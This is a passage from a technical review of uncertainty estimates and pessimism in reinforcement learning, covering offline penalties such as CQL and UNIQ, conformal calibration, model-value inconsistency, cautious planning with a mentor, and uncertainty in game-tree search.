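where n(s,a) is the number of times the action appears in the data and α is a constant. Take α = 5, an action worth 10 on average over 100 records and another worth 14 over 4 records, with nothing to follow. At δ = 0.5 their values are 9.6 and 11.9. At δ = 0.01 they are 8.9 and 8.6, so the choice changes.

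Counting actions proved difficult with neural networks. Hong and colleagues tried the feature-based count that O'Donoghue and colleagues had used for exploration, but it could not reliably separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones in the same state, a distinction that offline agents depend on. They therefore count only states and lower the values of unrecorded actions with a term like CQL's. They make this term stronger where δ is small or the state is rare.

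The label δ may be inaccurate. The proof covers only value functions stored as tables, and it shows that the bound holds for some α, which the designer has to find. If α is too small, a value labelled "90 per cent" may be too high more than 10 per cent of the time. For the version with CQL's term, the guarantee covers state values but not the values of individual actions.

While acting, the agent compares the TD errors that each level δ produces on the transitions seen so far. Hong and colleagues use these errors in place of likelihood, so levels with smaller errors should get more weight. (Their printed formula does the reverse, presumably by mistake.) In the version with counts, this test favours levels with smaller penalties. Even if the environment matches the data exactly, a level that subtracts 1 at every step will have a TD error of about 1, while a level with no penalty will have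 an average error of zero. TD errors can also be small when the values are consistent with one another but wrong, as in the three-state chain.

Hong and colleagues' illustration used a grid with lava, in which the agent moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time in the data but only 15 per cent in use, so less caution was the right response. Over ten episodes their agent became less cautious and found the short path, while strongly penalised CQL kept to the long one. The test would have been harder for this rule if the environment had become more dangerous.

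Tests on 17 Atari games, with five runs each, gave mixed evidence for adapting δ. With data from early in a DQN agent's training, the adaptive agent scored 77.8 and a version with fixed δ scored 64.7, on a scale where a fully trained DQN scores 100. An ordinary ensemble that chose among its members in the same way scored 75.3. On two small samples from the whole of DQN's training, adapting δ added 2.9 and 4.2 points, well within the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

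Hong and colleagues' method can also learn upper bounds, which help if the agent later gets to explore. The agent then takes the action with the highest upper bound among those whose lower bound is acceptable. After additional online training on five games, this agent had the best score on four. Its score in Asterix rose from 25.9 to 159.5, while CQL's rose from 18.6 to 52.7.

### Split conformal prediction

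Disagreement among critics has no natural scale, so a spread of 0.5 might be alarming in one task and trivial in another. Split conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error margins to any model's predictions, can set a scale from data.

Suppose a model predicts travel times, and someone wants a margin of error that covers the next trip with 90 per cent probability. They set aside 19 trips that the model has not trained on, measure the size of its error on each, and use the eighteenth smallest as the margin. If the next trip's error is ranked with these 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so the chance that it falls within the first 18 is 18/20, or 90 per cent. In general, with n held-out errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − δ)(n + 1) rounded up.

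This works even for a bad model, although the margin will be wide. It requires only that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. This condition fails when a policy takes the agent to states that are rare in the data.

The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. If 80 per cent of trips are on weekdays, a margin that covers all weekday trips and half of weekend trips has 90 per cent coverage overall, a figure that would mislead anyone who drives only at weekends.

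### UNIQ: a degree of pessimism for each state

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) combines critic disagreement with conformal calibration to vary pessimism from state to state. The method builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates unrecorded actions. IQL learns V(s) as an expectile of the recorded actions' values, an average that weights values above it by τ and values below it by 1 − τ. If a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, the expectile is 10τ, which is 5 (the plain average) for τ = 0.5 and 9 for τ = 0.9. Choosing a high τ means assuming that the agent can do nearly as well as the best recorded action.

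IQL uses the same τ everywhere. UNIQ calculates one for each state:

1. It trains three value estimates, or heads, at each of the levels 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The standard deviation σ(s) of the three heads at 0.7 is the disagreement.
2. It sets aside 20 per cent of the data and computes the absolute TD error of the average 0.7 head on each held-out transition. The conformal threshold q̂ is the 90th percentile of these errors.
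3. It divides disagreement by the threshold, u(s) = σ(s)/q̂, and converts the result into a level:

τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) × sigmoid(−5(u(s) − 1))

For most tasks, τ_min is 0.5 and τ_max is 0.9. With q̂ = 2, a disagreement of 0.4 gives τ = 0.89, 2 gives 0.7, and 4 gives 0.50. The state with actions worth 0 and 10 then has a value of 8.9, 7 or 5, respectively.

UNIQ also subtracts an ordinary penalty, κσ(s′), from the next state's value in the target for Q. The penalty weight κ is the same for all states in a task.

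Upadhyay correctly describes the conformal step as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. Since q̂ is a single number, it cannot change how states rank by uncertainty. The guarantee for q̂ also concerns TD errors, while UNIQ applies q̂ to disagreement between heads. If every reward included a coin flip worth plus or minus 10, q̂ would be about 10 even with perfect values. A disagreement of 4, which led to full caution when q̂ was 2, would now give τ = 0.88, although the data would cover the state no better than before. Because all nine heads learn from the same Q-network, their predictions can also agree where that network is wrong.

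The description also gives two different algorithms for using τ(s), and the scores could come from either. In the main text, τ(s) is used to train a separate value network, V, while Q learns from the heads at their fixed levels. V affects only the weight exp(3(Q − V)) with which the policy imitates each recorded action. Lowering V in a state multiplies the weights of all its actions by the same factor, so the state counts for more in training but the relative weights of its actions don't change. In the appendix, τ(s) multiplies the levels of the heads themselves, which puts the middle head between 0.35 and 0.63 for most tasks, so the adjustment also affects the Q-values.

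### What UNIQ's results support

On nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averages 85.2, IQL 81.6 and EDAC 92.9. UNIQ scores higher than IQL on every dataset, by between 0.1 and 8.1 points. Upadhyay measured UNIQ's peak memory use at 250 megabytes and estimated EDAC's at ten times as much.

UNIQ's gain over IQL may be smaller than it looks. UNIQ is a preprint by a single author, and its scores are averages over three runs. The baseline scores come from Tarasov and colleagues' table of final policies, but a caption labels UNIQ's scores "on best". If that means they were taken at the best point during training, the comparison favors UNIQ. Tarasov and colleagues record full training histories partly because the choice between best and final scores can bias comparisons. On the hopper datasets, IQL's scores also varied between runs by 4 to 8 points, about as much as UNIQ's gains there.

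Upadhyay's ablation, which changes or removes one component at a time, covers four datasets with one run each. It includes this comparison of fixed penalties:

| κ | halfcheetah-medium | hopper-medium | hopper-medium-replay | walker2d-medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
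| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 45.3 |
| Chosen per task | 45.8 | 54.9 | 59.3 | 77.4 | 59.4 |

A penalty of κ = 1 gives a score of 77.4 on walker2d-medium but only 13.7 on hopper-medium-replay, which contains all the data collected while training a hopper policy to a mediocre level. Several other runs with large penalties ended between 13 and 17 on that dataset, so the low score is probably not due to chance. This is the most useful result in the paper because it shows how badly a penalty that is harmless on one dataset can fail on another.

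The case for choosing κ per task is weaker. Upadhyay gives the chosen κ as 0 for hopper-medium-replay and 0.5 for the other three tasks, but the last row's scores for those three exactly match the κ = 1 row. With the table's scores for the stated κ values, the average falls to 57.2, slightly below the 57.7 for no penalty. Scores also vary a lot between runs. Another run with κ = 0 and apparently the same settings scored 74.7 on walker2d-medium instead of 82.5.

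The ablation also doesn't show that conformal calibration helps. Upadhyay compares a score of 16.1 on hopper-medium-replay without calibration to 59.3 for the full method, but the two runs also differ in κ, which was 1 without calibration and 0 in the full method. With calibration and κ = 1, the score is 13.7. A version with a single head per level, which has no disagreement to calibrate, averages 59.1 over the four datasets, compared with 59.4 for the full method.

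The full method's ablation score of 59.3 on hopper-medium-replay is also far below its headline score of 101.6. The headline score averages runs 0, 1 and 2, while the ablation uses only run 0. If run 0 had scored 59.3 in both, the other two runs would have to average about 123, well above any score in the comparison for that dataset, so the ablation must have differed in some way. Shorter training could explain the gap, since Upadhyay reports that scores on this dataset stay low for about 700,000 of the million training steps and then rise quickly.

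### Choosing the size of the penalty

Upadhyay writes that he chose κ from the returns in held-out data. Those returns came from the old policy, but the choice should depend on the returns the new policy would get. Estimating these from fixed data requires a value function, and the value function's reliability is already in doubt.

Many researchers have chosen settings by running the candidates in the simulator. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, report that earlier methods often relied on extensive, undocumented online evaluation for this purpose. This makes comparisons unfair and hides interaction with the environment that an offline method is supposed to avoid. They propose a protocol that counts the online trials each method uses for tuning. The protocol would matter for most of the methods here, since An and colleagues picked SAC-N's ensemble size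 and EDAC's η separately for different datasets, and Tarasov and colleagues had to retune CQL heavily for each group of tasks.

Some recent methods seem less sensitive to the size of the penalty. In *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance held up over a broad range of penalties and was best at moderate values, and adding critics stopped helping after a modest number. The method in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs only two critics. It chooses the next action in the TD target using a lower bound, the critics' mean minus β times their spread. With two critics and β = 1, this bound is the smaller of the two values. The chosen action must stay close to the one the policy would take, which limits how much harm a poor β can do.

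Other researchers have tried to learn the strength of the penalty. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) replaces CQL's single coefficient with a network that outputs one for each state. The coefficient rises where the policy gives recorded actions too little probability and falls where it gives them enough. It therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, not on an estimate of the value's error. The designer still sets how far the policy may move. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) adjusts how cautiously it combines an ensemble's values during training, and is meant to do so without settings that need tuning for each task.

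Any rule based on disagreement also depends on which kinds of uncertainty the disagreement measures. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which proposes an alternative to explicit penalties, notes that variance across an ensemble of learned environment models mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so penalties based on it share some of the flaws of penalties based on return variance.

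To show whether adaptation itself helps, an experiment has to compare an adaptive rule with several fixed penalties and keep everything else the same. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) does this by comparing training with no penalty, with three fixed strengths, and with a strength that follows the critics' disagreement up to the highest fixed strength. A separate check with eight runs moves the recorded action in each of 128 held-out state-action pairs towards a random action in five equal steps and evaluates the critic at every step. This tests the critic on actions increasingly unlike the data, where warnings matter most for an offline agent.

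## When low scores make an agent cautious: tests under changed conditions

Even an agent that was free to explore during training may later face conditions it has never met. A reliability score could help if it is low wherever the agent's value estimates no longer hold, so that the agent falls back on familiar behavior. This works only if the score responds to the change and the fallback is still safe afterward.

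### Several estimates of one value

Some agents learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward, as well as a critic. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that such an agent can estimate the same value in many ways. It can use the critic's value for the current state, or look one or more steps ahead in the model and use the critic only for the state it arrives at:

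v₀ = V(s)

v₁ = r₁ + γV(s₁)

v₂ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂)

Here r₁, r₂, s₁ and s₂ are the model's predictions. If the model and the critic were both exact, all these estimates would be equal. Their standard deviation σ, the model-value inconsistency, therefore serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and the agent can compute it without an ensemble.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can take a familiar or an unfamiliar route. On the familiar route, the critic values every state at 10 and the model predicts a reward of 1 per step. On the unfamiliar route, the critic values the starting state at 12 and the next two predicted states at 8 and 5, and the model predicts rewards of 1 and then 0.

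| Steps ahead | Familiar route | Unfamiliar route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05 |
| Mean μ | 10 | 8.4 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0 | 2.8 |

The agent rates each route at μ + βσ. With β = −1, the unfamiliar route scores 5.6, so the agent takes the familiar one. With β = 1, the unfamiliar route scores 11.3, so the agent explores it. The agent would also have picked the unfamiliar route if it had used only the critic's value of 12.

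Random rewards alone do not make the estimates disagree, because each estimate is an average over possible outcomes. With an accurate model and critic, every estimate for the lottery ticket would be −$0.50. If the agent samples single futures from its model instead of averaging over them, some of the randomness adds to σ.

Estimates can agree and still be wrong. The familiar column would look the same if the model wrongly predicted a reward of 1 forever and the critic had learned to match it. This is a particular concern for agents such as Dreamer, which trains its critic only on futures that its model generates, so training reduces the disagreement whether or not the model is correct.

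### Staying away from an unfamiliar cell

To test caution, Filos and colleagues used a grid of 25 cells. They collected 500 steps of data with a random policy that started in one corner, and removed every transition into or out of the opposite corner. During training, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 10 per cent of the time. For the test, they raised this rate to 50 per cent.

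In each cell, the cautious agent took the action with the lowest σ, computed from five estimates. Filos and colleagues calculated the probability that the agent would be in the held-out corner after each of the first 150 steps, and repeated this for 100 training runs. Both this agent and one that used an ordinary ensemble of critics were less likely to be there than a random policy. Filos and colleagues conclude that avoiding inconsistency is robust to the change.

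This is weak evidence that caution protects an agent. Every reward in the grid is zero, so the held-out corner is not dangerous and an agent loses no reward by avoiding it. A random policy is also a weak baseline for avoiding the corner. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, a random policy spends 4 per cent of its time in each cell in the long run. An agent that always headed away from the corner would be there on roughly one step in a thousand at most, even with the extra noise.

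Moreover, raising the noise from 10 to 50 per cent does not change any action's σ. The agent computes σ from the learned model and the critic, which stay the same until it retrains. The cautious policy still worked because the unfamiliar cell had not moved. If the change had made a familiar cell dangerous, σ would not have risen to reflect the danger.

The inconsistency score can rise when the change brings new states. Filos and colleagues trained an agent called Muesli on five video games from Procgen, a suite that generates levels automatically, and tested it on levels it had not seen. The inconsistency was low on the training levels and higher on the new ones. When the agent trained on more levels, the inconsistency on new levels fell and the agent's game scores there improved. Filos and colleagues had added fixed random functions, much like those in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' method, to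 the networks' predictions of value and reward to keep the estimates from agreeing in unvisited states. With neural networks, the useful disagreement may therefore depend partly on such additions.

They also used σ as a bonus, on a harder task than the grid. A simulated walking robot received no reward for any step that would normally have earned less than a set threshold. At the highest threshold, Dreamer averaged 80 points out of a possible 1,000. Planning with the mean of the estimates raised this to 210, and adding the bonus raised it to 330, though over only three runs. The score improved the robot's return, which the grid test of caution could not have shown.

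### Caution with something to lose

*Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (Hans, 2014), a thesis on industrial problems such as gas turbine control, tested caution in tasks where it could reduce reward. The method estimates the environment from recorded transitions and calculates the resulting uncertainty in each value. The agent then applies the subtractive rule, Q(s,a) − ξσ(s,a), where σ is here the standard deviation of Q across the environments that fit the data. If that distribution is normal, the true value has a probability of about 84 per cent of exceeding this figure for ξ = 1, and about 98 per cent for ξ = 2. The planner has to apply the penalty in every round of its calculation, because a different choice in one state changes the values and uncertainties of the states that lead to it.

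Hans illustrates the rule with three states. In the first, the agent can stay and earn a guaranteed 0.1 per step. In the other two, it can gamble, with equal chances of winning 2 and losing 2.1, for an average of −0.05. In its record of 13 steps, the agent happened to win four of six gambles, for an average of 0.63.

An ordinary planner leaves the first state to gamble, because it values leaving at 2.65 and staying at 2.53. Hans sampled 1,000 environments that fit the data and found that both values had a standard deviation of more than 5 under this policy. A planner with ξ = 1 stays, because under its policy staying scores 0.99 − 0.56 = 0.43 and leaving scores 1.04 − 0.72 = 0.32. The data were misleading, and caution led to the better choice because the agent knew of an acceptable alternative.

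In a simulated archery task, choosing policies cautiously led to higher rewards. An archer can shoot from 25 positions, and the chance of a hit is 50 per cent from the middle but only 6 per cent from the corners. The random exploration data contain few shots from the edge, so one lucky hit there can make an edge position look excellent. Hans generated policies from 300 observations each and picked one out of every 25. Picking by estimated value gave an average reward of 0.43 per step, against 0.39 for picking at random. Picking by estimated value minus three standard deviations gave 0.48, close to the 0.5 that an archer could earn by always shooting from the middle.

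More data made the uncorrected values worse for a while. With 1,000 or 2,000 observations, the data included more lucky hits from the edge but still too few misses to show that they were luck, and choosing by value alone systematically selected poor policies.

Too much caution was also harmful. In another of Hans's tasks, a canoeist earns more the closer he gets to a waterfall, but has to start again if he goes over it. With plenty of data, ξ = 0.5 reduced the number of poor policies and raised the average reward. With ξ = 1 there were still fewer poor policies, but the average fell. With little data, high values of ξ gave poor results because the random exploration had mostly stayed near the start, where rewards are low, and the penalty made the agent prefer the familiar but unrewarding actions there.

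A cautious agent can also miss a danger, as a third task shows. The agent carries flags to a goal, and the shortest route passes next to a trap that it occasionally slips into. If the data contain no slips from the cell beside the trap, the short route looks better than it is. With 1,000 or 2,000 observations, even the ranking that subtracted three standard deviations tended to select poor policies, although less so than the ranking by value alone. Hans notes that a larger penalty would help here but might outweigh the values when there is less data.

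### Avoiding the unknown and avoiding risk

Hans separates epistemic uncertainty from the risk of a bad outcome in a single run. Both can lead to the same decision. An agent may decline a gamble because its estimate of the odds is uncertain, or because it is risk-averse even when the odds are known.

Collecting more data can show whether an agent declines a gamble because its value estimate is uncertain or because the outcomes vary. Suppose the agent can take a certain 0.1 or a gamble that wins 2 or loses 1.5 with equal chances. The gamble has a higher average, 0.25, but the standard deviation of a single outcome is 1.75. After 25 recorded gambles, the standard error of the average is 0.35. An agent that subtracts this from an estimate of 0.25 gets −0.10 and declines. After 400 gambles, the standard error is about 0.09, so the adjusted value is 0.16 and the agent accepts. An agent that subtracts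 the standard deviation of the outcome instead gets −1.50 in both cases and declines however much data it collects.

Avoiding a gamble with well-known odds can still be right if a single loss would bankrupt the agent's owner. The mistake is to use a measure of missing knowledge to make an agent avoid variable outcomes, or the reverse. An agent that avoids only the unknown will accept a gamble that can ruin its owner, as long as the gamble is well documented. One that avoids only variable outcomes may enter an unexplored area because nothing bad has happened there yet.

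### When the familiar action is dangerous

The cautious planner in the three-state example can choose a guaranteed reward. Without such an option, penalizing uncertainty may not change the agent's choice. If two unfamiliar actions have values of 4 and 6 and both have an uncertainty of 10, subtracting the uncertainty gives −6 and −4. The agent still picks the second action, so the penalty has not made it safer.

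The result is worse if the fallback only seems safe. Suppose a self-driving car has stopped thousands of times on quiet streets and learned that stopping has a value of −1, with almost no uncertainty. Driving past an unfamiliar obstacle has an estimated value of −5 and an uncertainty of 10, so subtracting the uncertainty with κ = 1 gives −15, and the car stops. This is sensible on a quiet street. On a level crossing with a train approaching, the true value of stopping might be −1,000. If the critic doesn't distinguish the crossing from a street, its estimate for stopping has the same low uncertainty in both places, and the penalty for driving past the obstacle pushes the car towards the worse action.

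Doing nothing is still an action, and its consequences depend on the state. Freezing may be safe for a robot arm that is holding nothing, but not for one that is holding something hot over a person's hand. A designer has to establish in which states the fallback is safe, and the agent's experience of the fallback in other states is a poor substitute for this.

Changed conditions can also make a good habit harmful. In the original version of the canoe task, a canoeist who holds his position drifts by a random amount each step, up to a limit set by the turbulence. If he is two units from the waterfall and the limit is 1.5, he cannot go over on the next step. If the limit rises to 2.5, he has a 10 per cent chance of going over. A score based on the old data would still be highest for the spot where he had spent the most time, so he would return there if he followed it.

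### A better action that stays untried

Caution can also preserve its own mistakes. Under the multiplicative rule from the Osaro patent, with Qmin = 0, an action's adjusted value is its estimated value times its confidence score:

| Action | Q | c | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Untried | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Suppose both estimates are correct. A greedy agent always takes the familiar action and misses out on 5 each time. The untried action's score rises only when the agent tries it, so the score stays at 0.1. The agent sees no sign of a problem because the familiar action keeps returning 5, as predicted.

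The patent's random noise does not help, because it has practically no effect on the choice between the two actions. Its standard deviation here is at most 0.4, while the gap between the actions is 4.

The agent switches once the untried action's score exceeds 0.5. With μ = 0.01, the patent's rule raises the score by at most 0.01 per trial, and at that rate the switch takes 41 trials. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks the untried action on 5 per cent of its visits to the state, so it needs about 820 visits. If the action leads to a state where the next score is also 0.1 and stays there, each trial adds 0.001 and the agent needs about 8,000 visits. Designers often reduce ε over time, so the agent may stop making random trials before the score is high enough.

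The subtractive rule can trap an agent in the same way. If the untried action's uncertainty is 6 and κ = 1, its adjusted value is 4, which is still below 5. Over-penalised offline agents have a similar problem, though they could not have tried the action anyway.

### Forced trials and optimism

Guaranteeing every action a minimum number of trials is a more systematic remedy than random choice. R-Max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, gives each action the highest possible value until the agent has tried it a set number of times. In the example above, the untried action would immediately look better than the familiar one.

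However, the agent also has to try the bad actions. In Hans's comparison on the task with the trap, R-Max earned 469 points over 5,000 steps even when it required only one trial of each action, while methods that weighed uncertainty against estimated value earned between 521 and 565. The lower score matters little in a simulated maze, but even one forced trial may be too many if the trap is a real cliff.

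Hans therefore suggests making ξ negative during exploration and positive afterwards. QU-SAC's λ allows the same switch. During the optimistic phase, the agent gathers evidence about actions whose values it could previously only guess, so the later penalty should fall mainly on actions it still knows little about.

How long the optimistic phase lasts depends on ξ. In the trap task, an agent with ξ = −0.1 stopped entering the trap to explore after fewer than 300 steps, while one with ξ = −1 was still entering it after 1,000. Optimism also fails if the uncertainty estimate is too low. In a task where an agent can drift downstream to a reward of 5 or struggle upstream to one of 10,000, a simplified version of Hans's method often kept taking the smaller reward. It earned about 0.6 million points in 5,000 steps, while a version that passed the bonus back through the values of earlier states earned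 3.2 million.

This approach works best when the agent trains in a simulator or another setting where mistakes do little harm. It can only teach the agent about conditions that occur during training. In the Procgen tests, training on more levels reduced the inconsistency on unseen ones, which suggests that varied training helps prepare an agent for new conditions. It still wouldn't let the agent detect that conditions had changed.

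### A pessimist with a mentor

If trials are too dangerous for the agent, someone more competent can carry them out. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent keeps a list of possible world-models, each with a probability that it updates from experience. It selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then follows the policy with the best worst-case value across them. Suppose one model has a probability of 0.90 and another 0.06. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in both, while a new action is worth 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and tries the new action. If β is raised to 0.95, it also includes the second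 model and takes the familiar action, because the new one could be worth 0.

The agent is pessimistic about which world it is in, but it still averages over chance outcomes within each world. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which a more extreme approach, maximising the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour according to their current probabilities, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If its own value is 0.5, the mentor's is 0.9 and the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, it asks 20 per cent of the time. It always asks if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Low scores therefore lead the agent to ask for help, whereas a purely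 pessimistic agent would stick to the familiar action or choose among equally bad ones.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

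The paper's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, consider a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No experience before E can make this model less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough to keep it on the list, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better action or asks the mentor. This works even if the designers never thought of E, as long as the agent's set of models includes this one.

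The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the model in which E ends all reward. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound to 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999999. Having the mentor make decisions for a period before the agent takes over can increase w considerably, because it rules out other models. But the bound applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent this pessimistic would also avoid an unprecedented success unless the mentor achieved it first.

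The theorem also covers only who chooses the action that directly causes E. Suppose the agent's earlier decisions have led to a point where every available action causes E. All worst-case values are then zero, so the agent asks the mentor, who cannot prevent E. The theorem still holds because the mentor chose the last action.

Cohen and Hutter present the agent as a formal ideal. It is computationally tractable only for very simple sets of models. The guarantees about its performance and requests for help hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes to get there. The agent must also be able to reach the mentor at every step, and a car on a level crossing may not have time for that.

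## Reliability estimates in game-tree search

A program that plays chess or Go has the exact rules, so it can look ahead without learning a model of its environment. It usually cannot search to the end of the game, so it uses a learned value function to evaluate the positions where the search stops. Researchers have used reliability scores to decide how long such a program should search, to steer it towards unfamiliar positions, and to choose which positions it should train from.

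### How one wrong evaluation misleads a search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each round, or simulation, starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

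Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

until it reaches a position outside the tree. Here P(a) is the prior, N(a) counts the simulations that have gone through move a, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The network evaluates the new position, called a leaf, and the program adds this value to the averages along the path. Q(a) is therefore the average of all the leaf values found below move a. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

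Averaging over 500 leaves reduces an error in one leaf's value to a five-hundredth of its size. The error does more harm by changing where the search goes next. Suppose a player considers a move that allows two replies. One is harmless, with a value of 0.1 to the opponent and a prior of 0.95. The other wins the game for the opponent, but the network gives it a prior of 0.05 and evaluates the resulting position at −0.5 from the opponent's side. With an exploration constant of c = 1.1, the search will not try the winning reply a second time until about 550 simulations have gone through the player's move. Until then, the move appears to be worth about −0.1 to the player, although it loses. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per turn in training, divided among all its moves.

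In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) noticed a similar problem with good moves that get a poor first evaluation. During training, Wu's program KataGo, an open-source Go player based on AlphaZero, gives each move it has tried from the current position a minimum number of simulations. A move with a prior of 0.05 gets its second visit soon after the tenth simulation. This minimum doesn't apply to replies deeper in the tree, so it would not reveal the opponent's winning reply in the example.

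Large errors in leaf evaluations are most likely in positions unlike those seen in training. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that AlphaZero varies its moves at random only near the start of its training games, which limits the variety of later positions. The search then has to evaluate many positions that self-play rarely reached.

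### Stopping when more search would change nothing

Many positions need hardly any search. In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) gave a Go program 6,400 simulations per position. The program settled on its final choice with the first simulation in more than 62 per cent of positions, and it needed 692 simulations on average. A program that could recognise these positions could save most of its computing time.

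Lan and colleagues call a position uncertain after n simulations if, at that point or any later one, the search's preferred move is worse than its final choice by at least a small margin ε. They measure both moves by their values after the full search, so a switch between equally good moves does not count as uncertainty. This definition provides plenty of training labels without requiring knowledge of the best move, but the score therefore predicts whether more search would change the answer, not whether the answer is right.

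Their method, dynamic-simulation MCTS, trains two networks to predict this label. The first takes only the position as input and runs before the search begins. The second also takes statistics from the search so far, including each move's share of visits, its average value and the spread of its leaf values. It gets the same statistics for the most recent half of the simulations, which can reveal that the search is switching to another move. The program checks the second network's score at set points and stops the search if the score is below a threshold.

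The thresholds have to be strict because one premature stop can lose a game. Lan and colleagues report that all their predictors were more than 92 per cent accurate, but in their main test game even a predictor that always recommended stopping at 160 simulations would have been right over 90 per cent of the time, because fewer than 10 per cent of positions needed more.

That game was NoGo, a variant of Go in which capturing is illegal. The table compares dynamic stopping with ordinary search, in each case against an ordinary program that used a fixed number of simulations per move:

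| Method | Average simulations | Opponent's simulations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, at most 1,600 | 591 | 1,600 | 48.5% |
| Ordinary | 925 | 1,600 | about 42% |
| Dynamic, at most 6,400 | 2,453 | 6,400 | 46.5% |
| Ordinary | 2,400 | 6,400 | 34% |
| Dynamic, at most 4,000 | 1,584 | 1,600 | 61.4% |

Lan and colleagues summarise these savings as a 2.5-fold speed-up at a similar win rate. The program does become slightly weaker, since 46.5 per cent is more than three standard deviations below the 50 per cent that an equal player would win. Ordinary search with about the same number of simulations loses far more. In the last row, the program used the saved simulations on difficult positions and won 61 per cent of games, with practically the same average number of simulations as its opponent.

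This gain comes from choosing which positions to stop searching early. When Lan and colleagues stopped searches at random, the program played much worse than one that gave every move the same reduced number of simulations. A simpler score, one minus the network's highest move probability, worked for modest savings, with a win rate of 48.6 per cent at 925 simulations. When this score cut the number of simulations below about 40 per cent of the original, the program did worse than ordinary search. Lan and colleagues attribute this to a few critical positions that the score wrongly marked as easy. In 9×9 Go, with untuned thresholds, their method gave a speed-up of 1.66.

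### Carrying uncertainty up the tree

Dynamic stopping uses a score for the whole search. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, instead attach an uncertainty to every leaf and pass it up the tree together with the value. The leaf's variance comes from a network that learns by the uncertainty Bellman equation. The backup rule applies the same recursion at each step back towards the current position:

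variance here = variance of the reward estimate + γ² × variance at the next step

In a board game the program knows the rewards, so the first term is zero and only the leaf's uncertainty remains.

Each move then needs one figure for all the simulations that went through it. Oren and colleagues average their standard deviations:

σ(a) = (1/N(a)) × sum of the standard deviations from each simulation

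Suppose a move has 100 leaves, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.03. But the same network evaluated every leaf and may have made the same error in all of them. The rule therefore keeps σ at 0.3, an upper bound that holds even if the errors are perfectly correlated. More simulations reduce σ only if they reach leaves with lower standard deviations.

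When exploring, the agent replaces Q(a) in the search formula with Q(a) + βσ(a). It also needs a separate prior trained for exploration, because the ordinary one would bias the search towards familiar moves. Oren and colleagues suggest a negative β for offline learning but do not test it.

One test of epistemic search was to write programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where a program is a list of memory addresses. The agent earned a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 otherwise. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. The known solution uses six addresses, each with 16 possible values, so there are about 16.8 million sequences of that length. Over 15 runs, agents with epistemic search found correct programs in far fewer attempts than AlphaZero. The best version measured a program's novelty by its effect on an example input and output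 instead of by its text, so it did not waste effort on new programs that had the same effect as earlier ones.

The experiments also used DeepSea, the grid whose only large reward lies at the end of one exact path. They compared epistemic search with an agent that had the same kind of learned uncertainty but did not pass it through the tree. Epistemic search needed fewer interactions. When the agents also had to learn how the grid worked, only two of the other agent's five runs solved a grid of size 40, and none solved size 50. The search therefore seems to improve the uncertainty estimate as well as the value estimate. This evidence is indirect because the tests measured how well the agents explored, not how closely σ matched actual errors.

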